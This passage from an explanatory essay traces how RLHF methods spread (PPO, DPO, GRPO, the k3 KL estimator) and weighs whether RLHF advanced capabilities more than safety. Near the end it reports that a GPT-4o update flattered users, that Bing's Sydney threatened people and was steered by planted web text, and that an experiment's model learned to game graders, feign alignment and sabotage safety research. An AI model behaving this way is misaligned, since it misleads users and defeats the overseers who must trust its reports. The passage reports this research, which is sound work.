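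With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this by training and monitoring the labelers more closely. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate examples. The team, led by Christiano, again used PPO with a KL penalty, and gave the value function a separate network so that its early updates would not damage the policy. Schulman is not listed as an author or acknowledged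 in either the 2019 or the 2020 paper, but he co-authored the 2022 InstructGPT paper.

### People and papers

RLHF came to Anthropic through two of its founders. Amodei had co-authored all three of these papers, and Tom Brown had co-authored the first two. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's first full account of the method, follows the 2020 summarization procedure and uses PPO to stabilize training. Schulman joined the company more than two years later and stayed for six months.

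The Anthropic team set the KL coefficient at only 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. They found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the same measure of distance in their overoptimization paper later that year, so by then the two groups were influencing each other. Anthropic retrained its reward models on comparisons of answers from its latest policies. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on this fresher mixture.

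*Constitutional AI* (2022) then kept the RL stage but changed the source of the feedback on harmlessness. A language model compared answers using a written list of principles, and a reward model learned from those choices instead of people's.

DeepMind had helped invent RLHF, so it had little need to get the idea from elsewhere. Its dialogue agent Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), is the clearest evidence that RLHF doesn't depend on PPO, because it was trained with A2C. The researchers also tried V-MPO, a DeepMind algorithm that limits the KL divergence of each update much as TRPO does, and found that it took more computation without significantly improving performance. They did not test PPO. Like WebGPT, Sparrow showed raters quotations from the web as evidence. The paper describes this only as a similarity, and DeepMind's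 earlier system GopherCite had already quoted evidence.

Meta worked from the published RLHF recipe. *Llama 2* (2023) calls PPO the standard in the RLHF literature, but reports that Meta relied on rejection sampling for the first four of five successive versions of its chat model. Rejection sampling generates several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, and fine-tunes the model on it. The method resembles best-of-64 in WebGPT, except that Meta trained the model on the highest-scoring answers and so did not have to generate many answers for every user. Meta added PPO only after the fourth version, with Schulman's preferred clip of 0.2.

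### Code

Ziegler and colleagues released their code as lm-human-preferences. The public version supported only a 124-million-parameter model, but it gave outsiders a working example of PPO applied to text. In 2020 Leandro von Werra modeled the PPO trainer in TRL, an open-source library, on this code. TRL later became part of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models.

Public code probably mattered as much as the PPO paper in spreading the algorithm, because the paper barely described many of the details that made it work. Researchers who used this code could also inherit its settings. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes an alternative to PPO, used TRL's PPO as its baseline and kept the library's default values. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) examined RLHF training with PPO and GAE in more detail, and the Allen Institute for AI used PPO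 in Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024.

### What replaced PPO, and what survived

PPO is awkward to run on a language model because it requires holding the policy, reference model, reward model and value function in memory at once and generating new answers throughout training. Two later methods reduced these requirements.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, removes the RL loop. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalized RLHF objective:

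$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The reward-model loss therefore becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

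Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses ordinary supervised training to raise the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected answer $y_l$. It keeps the RLHF objective and its KL term but uses nothing from TRPO, GAE or PPO. Meta used DPO instead of PPO for Llama 3 in 2024.

In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives some evidence that this is a disadvantage. Its researchers fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions to math problems, sampled either once at the start or continually during training. The two methods did about equally well early on, but continual sampling was clearly ahead by the end.

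The same paper introduced GRPO, which keeps the RL loop and drops the value function. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of the others gets −0.58. If all four are correct, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, this is GAE at $\lambda = 1$ with the group average in place of the value function's prediction.

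The advantages then go into PPO's objective, with the same probability ratio and clip. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the choice of advantages is separate from the choice of loss, and tests group-relative advantages with a different loss. The clip had no effect in DeepSeek's first experiment, which made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1. It matters when developers reuse a batch or train on stale data.

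DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, the benchmark from Cobbe and Schulman's verifier paper, after RL on questions related to GSM8K and MATH. In January 2025 DeepSeek used GRPO on a larger scale for its reasoning model R1. Much of R1's reward came from checking whether an answer was correct, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. So after 2024, RL spread faster than the other parts of RLHF, and often without human feedback.

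| Lab | Year | System | RL algorithm | From Schulman's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 2017 | Robots and Atari | TRPO; A2C for Atari | TRPO |
| OpenAI | 2019 | GPT-2 fine-tuning | PPO | PPO and its code |
| OpenAI | 2020 | Summarization | PPO | PPO |
| Anthropic | 2022 | Helpful and harmless assistant | PPO | PPO |
| DeepMind | 2022 | Sparrow | A2C | No algorithm |
| Meta | 2023 | Llama 2 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | PPO |
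| DeepSeek | 2024 | DeepSeekMath | GRPO | Ratio, clip and KL estimator |

GRPO and its relatives have since become the most widely used algorithms for training with verifiable rewards, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Alibaba's Qwen 3 (2025) as following a recipe similar to R1's. MiniMax-M1 used a GRPO variant called CISPO, which caps the probability ratio but lets every token contribute to the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still builds on GRPO. But K2-V2, from December 2025, skipped RL and used only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining.

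### A blog post in the loss function

The last item in the table's DeepSeek row comes from a short post on Schulman's website. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained a trick from his own code and thanked Hilton and Nisan Stiennon for feedback. The problem is to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ from samples of $q$ when adding up every possibility would take too much computation or memory. In RLHF, $q$ is the policy and $p$ the reference model. With $r = p(x)/q(x)$, he compared three estimators:

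$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r$$

The first, $k_1$, follows from the definition and is right on average, but it is often negative, although the true divergence never is. The second, $k_2$, is never negative and varies much less, but it has a bias that is small when the distributions are close. To get $k_3$, Schulman added $r - 1$ to $k_1$. Adding $r - 1$ introduces no bias because it averages zero under $q$, and $k_3$ cannot be negative because $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$.

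Take a choice between two tokens, with $q = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $p = (0.6, 0.4)$. The ratio $r$ is 1.2 for the first token and 0.8 for the second, and the true divergence is 0.020:

| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.182 | 0.223 | 0.020 |
| $k_2$ | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| $k_3$ | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

Individual samples of $k_3$ vary much less than those of $k_1$ when the two distributions are close. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions and a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, while that of $k_3$ was 1.42 times. The advantage shrinks as the distributions move apart. At a true divergence of 0.5, the ratios were 2 and 1.7.

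Earlier RLHF systems subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies InstructGPT's estimator as $k_1$. DeepSeekMath moved the penalty from the reward to the loss to avoid complicating the group-relative advantages. It estimated the penalty with $k_3$, citing Schulman's post. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "Schulman's K3 estimator."

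The trouble is that training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value. KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes both the number attached to each sample and how often each sample comes up. Software that differentiates the estimate sees only the first effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what each estimator does when used as a loss:

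- $k_1$ has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise and no restraint at all.
- $k_2$, the biased estimator, gives the correct gradient.
- $k_3$ gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.

In the two-token example, the correct slope with respect to the first token's probability is −0.405, and $k_3$ gives −0.400, which is close enough. But if the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.9, the correct slope is −4.4, while $k_3$ averages −8.9. Most of that average comes from the one sample in ten that picks the first token, which has a slope of −80. So $k_3$ is least reliable when the policy has moved far from the reference model, which is also when the penalty matters most.

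Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the reference model, so $k_3$ does pull the policy toward the reference. But when $k_3$ is combined with a reward, it leads to a different final policy from the one the objective specifies. Tang and Munos call the pull incidental, because it comes entirely from the $r - 1$ term that Schulman added to reduce noise. They also show that penalizing each token separately ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. They found these problems in TRL, in the Allen Institute's Open Instruct library and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

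"A Comedy of Estimators" tested the options by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on math. Putting $k_1$ in the reward, as the older systems did, gives the correct gradient, and configurations with correct gradients produced better models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Putting $k_3$ in the loss gave a biased gradient but stable training. Training became unstable with $k_1$ in the loss and collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward.

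The mistake is not in Schulman's post, which is about estimating the value of KL divergence and does not discuss gradients. He mentions that RL researchers often use KL divergence only as a diagnostic. The mistake arose when people used a good estimator for a different purpose, and it then spread widely through public code.

Developers have since repaired it in several ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies $k_3$ by the probability ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the data. The ratio changes with the policy, so differentiating the product captures the effect the original missed. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains models that generate text by gradual refinement, found the exponential inside $k_3$ unstable and switched to $k_2$. Other papers, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave out the KL penalty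 and keep only the ratio and the clip.

Some training now avoids estimating the divergence from samples. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities at each token. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 matches these probabilities across the full vocabulary, which allows it to compute each token's divergence exactly. This requires considerable extra memory and engineering, which Schulman's estimators were meant to avoid.

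### Tinker and LoRA

Schulman now reaches other developers partly through Tinker, a service for post-training open-weight models that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025. Users write the training loop and choose the data and the loss, and the company runs the computation on its own hardware. PPO is one of the built-in losses, and the company publishes example programs for on-policy distillation. A small group can therefore try these methods without building the systems that large-scale RL normally requires.

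Tinker relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. In "LoRA Without Regret" (September 2025), Schulman and his colleagues found that LoRA matched the performance of full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, provided that it was applied to all layers and used a learning rate about ten times higher. It performed worse when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity.

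In RL, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and his colleagues attributed this to how little information RL provides. A supervised example contains something to learn at every token, whereas an RL episode supplies roughly one number, the advantage, however long the answer is, and a small adapter has enough capacity to learn from that. The result makes RL much cheaper to offer as a service, because many customers can share one copy of the base model and train only their own adapters.

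Models can end up alike even when training gets cheaper. In the September 2026 discussion with Patel, Schulman worried that open-weight models distilled from Anthropic's Claude all write alike. A developer who trains on another model's answers copies its style along with its skills, and skips the step in which people decide how the new assistant should behave.

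## Did RLHF advance capabilities more than safety?

Christiano and many of the colleagues who developed RLHF at OpenAI wanted to make AI safer, and their method went into ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom. Critics think RLHF sped up AI development more than it made AI safe. People debating this often conflate how much RLHF improved products, how much sooner it brought powerful AI, and how it affected safety. A method could transform a product, for example, but bring later breakthroughs forward by only a few days.

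The best-known exchange took place on the forum LessWrong in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Christiano defended his work, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied in the comments.

### Christiano's defense

Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it toward the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to break down eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail later. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection and move on to the harder problems.

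Debate and recursive reward modeling, two proposed successors to RLHF, also learn a reward from human judgments that are expensive to collect. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate alone.

Christiano responded to the charge that he had sped up AI by arguing that RLHF mattered little to the companies' income at the time. He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF once it was worth money. He also argued that holding it back would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. Schulman expressed a related worry to Patel in 2024, saying he preferred a steady release of slightly better systems to a lockdown that let potential energy build up.

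The overhang argument is the weakest part of the defense. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, points out that earlier work normally lets people do more later. Progress slows again only if something else is in short supply. *What just happened?* criticizes safety researchers for using the argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding in turn, which leaves little that could still slow progress. The most plausible remaining bottleneck was computer hardware. But several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of explosive progress from software alone, in which case a hardware shortage would not make up for the lost time.

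### Ten billion dollars, or a few weeks

Habryka thought RLHF had removed a barrier to commercial use. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but the two were counting different things. Habryka meant all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, so ChatGPT would have added 2–5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. They still disagreed about how much time it amounted to:

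- Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) one to two weeks closer. Counting everything, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks.
- Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought this money would do three to five times as much to speed up AGI as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. That alone turns one to two weeks into three to ten. The rest came largely from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

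These guesses are about ChatGPT's release, for which RLHF was only partly responsible. Habryka put RLHF's share at half or more, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks, before allowing for other people doing the same work. Christiano gave a much lower figure in a footnote added long afterward, guessing that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. He placed himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI in that period, but outside the top 10.

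Christiano argued that a week wasn't a lot to lose, because people did so little in an average week of 2018 to reduce the risks. This assumes that the lost time comes out of the quiet years before ChatGPT. Habryka was more worried about the later years, when he expected a race between Microsoft and Google, with more companies involved, to make regulation harder and caution rarer. An estimate in weeks mostly leaves out these effects. The later period now looks short. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

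Both men probably underestimated the boom. *What just happened?* cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. But that figure doesn't show how much of the boom ChatGPT caused, let alone how much RLHF did. The large gap between what language models could do and what the public thought they could do was going to close eventually, and Christiano expected GPT-4 to close it if ChatGPT didn't.

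### Would Schulman have built it anyway?

Christiano's claim that others would have done the work rests partly on his belief that Schulman would have built ChatGPT or something equally good without the earlier RLHF research. His reasons were that Schulman specialized in RL, had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3, and had similar taste in research.

Habryka wasn't convinced. Schulman cared about safety, and Habryka's best guess was that a forceful argument about RLHF's commercial effects would have kept Schulman from working on it. Christiano answered, "I think John wants to make useful stuff, so I doubt this."

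Schulman told Patel in 2024 that GPT-3 made him redirect his team, which supports Christiano on one point. Habryka was right that Schulman cared about safety. Schulman had co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," and he later left OpenAI to work on alignment. *What just happened?* recalls him presenting WebGPT as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Such reasons helped persuade several safety-minded researchers, including Hilton, to join. So Schulman did respond to safety arguments, but the ones he is known to have acted on were for building something. There is no sign that he ever gave up a useful project because it might speed up the industry. On balance, Christiano's guess looks better, though nobody seems to have tried the argument Habryka had in mind.

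Schulman was also not the only person who could have done it. Habryka said he would find it more persuasive if RLHF teams had appeared at other labs without ties to Christiano's circle, and he thought that only Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, which came out two months before ChatGPT. But Sparrow was not independent of that circle, because DeepMind had helped invent RLHF, and Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. Meta's RLHF work on Llama 2 came after ChatGPT had shown that the method was worthwhile.

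Christiano conceded that most of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and started working only with later models. He had misjudged the necessary model size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on methods suited to small models while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. He also thought that the best case against his group concerned its part in training large language models, and that RLHF mattered less.

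### How much RLHF improved the product

InstructGPT is the best public evidence. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers, mostly to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. In the best-known result, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples.

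*What just happened?* cites the 1.3-billion result against Christiano and says the losing GPT-3 had already had supervised fine-tuning, but this misreads the comparison. The InstructGPT paper's main chart scores every model against a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, whereas the GPT-3 that lost to the 1.3-billion model was the original one. The result therefore measures the combined effect of demonstrations and RL, while Christiano's claim was about what RL adds to demonstrations. Quality rose with a better prompt, again with supervised fine-tuning and again with PPO, so RL did add something, but a good deal less than the 1.3-billion result suggests.

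Christiano's own evidence came from two commercial OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. He had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. But text-davinci-002 had learned from human ratings too. As another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained, its training examples included model outputs that reviewers had rated highest. The two models may also have differed in their other data. Comparing them therefore gives some evidence about the value of PPO but very little about the value of human feedback. Schulman's 2024 statement that several rounds of supervised fine-tuning on corrected outputs could have come close to ChatGPT has the same limitation, because people would still have been judging what the model wrote.

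A rival explanation for ChatGPT's success is that it was free and easy to use. Schulman lent this some support by telling Patel that OpenAI had released another RL-trained model shortly before ChatGPT, and that with a chat interface it would have come "decently close." But because that model also used RL, his remark shows only that the interface mattered too. The earlier model had been out for only a few days when ChatGPT launched, so its failure to cause a sensation means little. One commenter who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better on the day ChatGPT was released, which the interface alone wouldn't explain.

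Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in February 2023, insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka saw it as the missing experiment, a strong model that was trained with the next best method after RLHF and was too erratic to sell. But the claim that Sydney had no RLHF came from guesses by the writer Gwern. Other commenters pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither of those used PPO. This suggests that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney also read web pages, and users planted text online to steer it. Sydney and ChatGPT differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to be strong evidence.

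One useful idea from the argument over Sydney is that RLHF may improve a typical answer only a little but still prevent many of the worst ones. A large company decides whether to release a chatbot mainly by its worst answers. If both are true, both men could be right. Head-to-head comparisons would show modest gains, as Christiano said, but RLHF could still turn a demonstration into something a company would release as a product.

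Post-training as a whole clearly mattered. In May 2024, the current GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, which means it would win about 64% of votes when people chose between the two models' answers. Schulman told Patel that most of this gain came from post-training. He attributed it to better and larger datasets, new kinds of annotation and repeated rounds of deployment, so RLHF accounts for only part of the gain.

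The 2023 estimates also leave out later progress. The RL methods that labs used for RLHF, especially PPO, led to GRPO and to reasoning models trained on checkable answers, so some of the progress since 2024 may count as an effect of RLHF. It is hard to say how much, because labs could have used RL to train language models on math problems without ever collecting human preferences.

### What it did for safety

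If RLHF makes a chatbot sellable by preventing its worst answers, its commercial and safety benefits are partly the same. OpenAI described it that way in its 2023 GPT-4 announcement, which credits a "post-training alignment process" with making the model more factual, as quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treats this overlap as an advantage, because companies will adopt a safety method without pressure if it also improves their products. Critics worry about the same overlap and see no reason to credit safety researchers with something companies wanted anyway.

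What RLHF can't do is a separate matter. Stephen Casper and colleagues catalogued its problems in "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2023), and sorted them by where they arise:

- **Human feedback.** Evaluators make mistakes, have their own biases, and cannot judge work that is too hard for them. A model can learn to mislead them.
- **The reward model.** One score cannot represent people who want different things. Even with perfect data, a reward model may learn the wrong rule, which the policy then exploits.
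- **The policy.** A model can do well in training and badly in new situations, and RL tends to make its outputs less varied.

They thought better practice could fix some of these but called others fundamental, meaning developers would have to get around them with a method other than RLHF.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, follows from the first problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because the model had started flattering people and endorsing bad ideas. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had released the update after good results in its standard tests and user trials, although a few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

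Schulman had described milder versions to Patel a year earlier. Raters usually saw one message at a time, so a long answer looked more complete than a short one that ended with a question. This may have taught models to be wordy. He also suspected that some raters were pasting their tasks into a chatbot and submitting its answers. In code, the same mechanism may reward needless error handling. Lopopolo (2026), in *Aligned to whom?*, blames that habit on non-experts who approved of it during training. This is an engineer's opinion without data, but it fits the pattern.

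Developers can reduce such faults when they look for them. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that AI agents doing research had found post-training methods that reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, including sycophancy and deception, without reducing capability. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat the ideas of experienced human researchers. People already knew how to measure these failures, whereas OpenAI had lacked such a measure for sycophancy in April 2025.

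### Chat and long tasks

"The way we train them with RLHF, that does feel very safe," Schulman told Patel in 2024, because the model is only trying to produce a message that people approve of. He added that a model carrying out a long series of actions with tools might have an incentive to do strange things along the way. Even then, he expected it to aim only for a good final output. He found it hard to see why a model would try to take over the world in order to write an app, though a goal like "make money" worried him more.

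The caveat has turned out to be the important part. In November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid published an experiment on reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task. They gave a model documents describing some cheats, such as ending a program early so that the grader recorded a pass, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to pretend to be aligned and to sabotage safety research, though neither had been rewarded. So the harm did not stop at a bad piece of code, as Schulman's reasoning would suggest. However, the team had made the cheats easy to discover, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

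The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. This seems to be a very direct test of Schulman's distinction.

*On AI Alignment As It Stands* lists three remedies that did work: preventing the model from learning to cheat, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behavior. With inoculation prompting, the model learns to cheat when told to and cheats less under normal prompts. More varied safety training is still RLHF, applied to more kinds of situations, so the failure may have come more from how narrowly developers had used RLHF than from the method itself.

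Longer tasks also make oversight harder. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models might now act on their own for hours, days or weeks, and that checking individual actions was no longer enough to follow what they were trying to do. Zvi (2024) notes in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* that Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment until May 2024, had already warned that the techniques Schulman used would not work on much more capable systems. On the podcast, Schulman partly agreed, saying that current methods might not be enough for high-stakes uses.

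People who work on alignment mostly think well of today's models and worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about the future. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but that the stakes have risen faster. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Diogo Almeida, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, argues in *What's next after RLHF?* (2026) that RLHF produced assistants for people who stay involved, while software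 that runs unsupervised needs correct decisions with an honest measure of confidence.

Schulman now emphasizes choosing the right goal. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese report of Schulman's September 2026 discussion with Patel, he called this choice the first element of alignment and the part that people will hold on to longest, even if AI takes over all the technical work. He said post-training teams need so many people because someone has to judge how a model should behave in countless different situations. He also said that models trained with RL keep returning to the same themes and character names in their fiction, the loss of variety that Casper and colleagues had described three years earlier.
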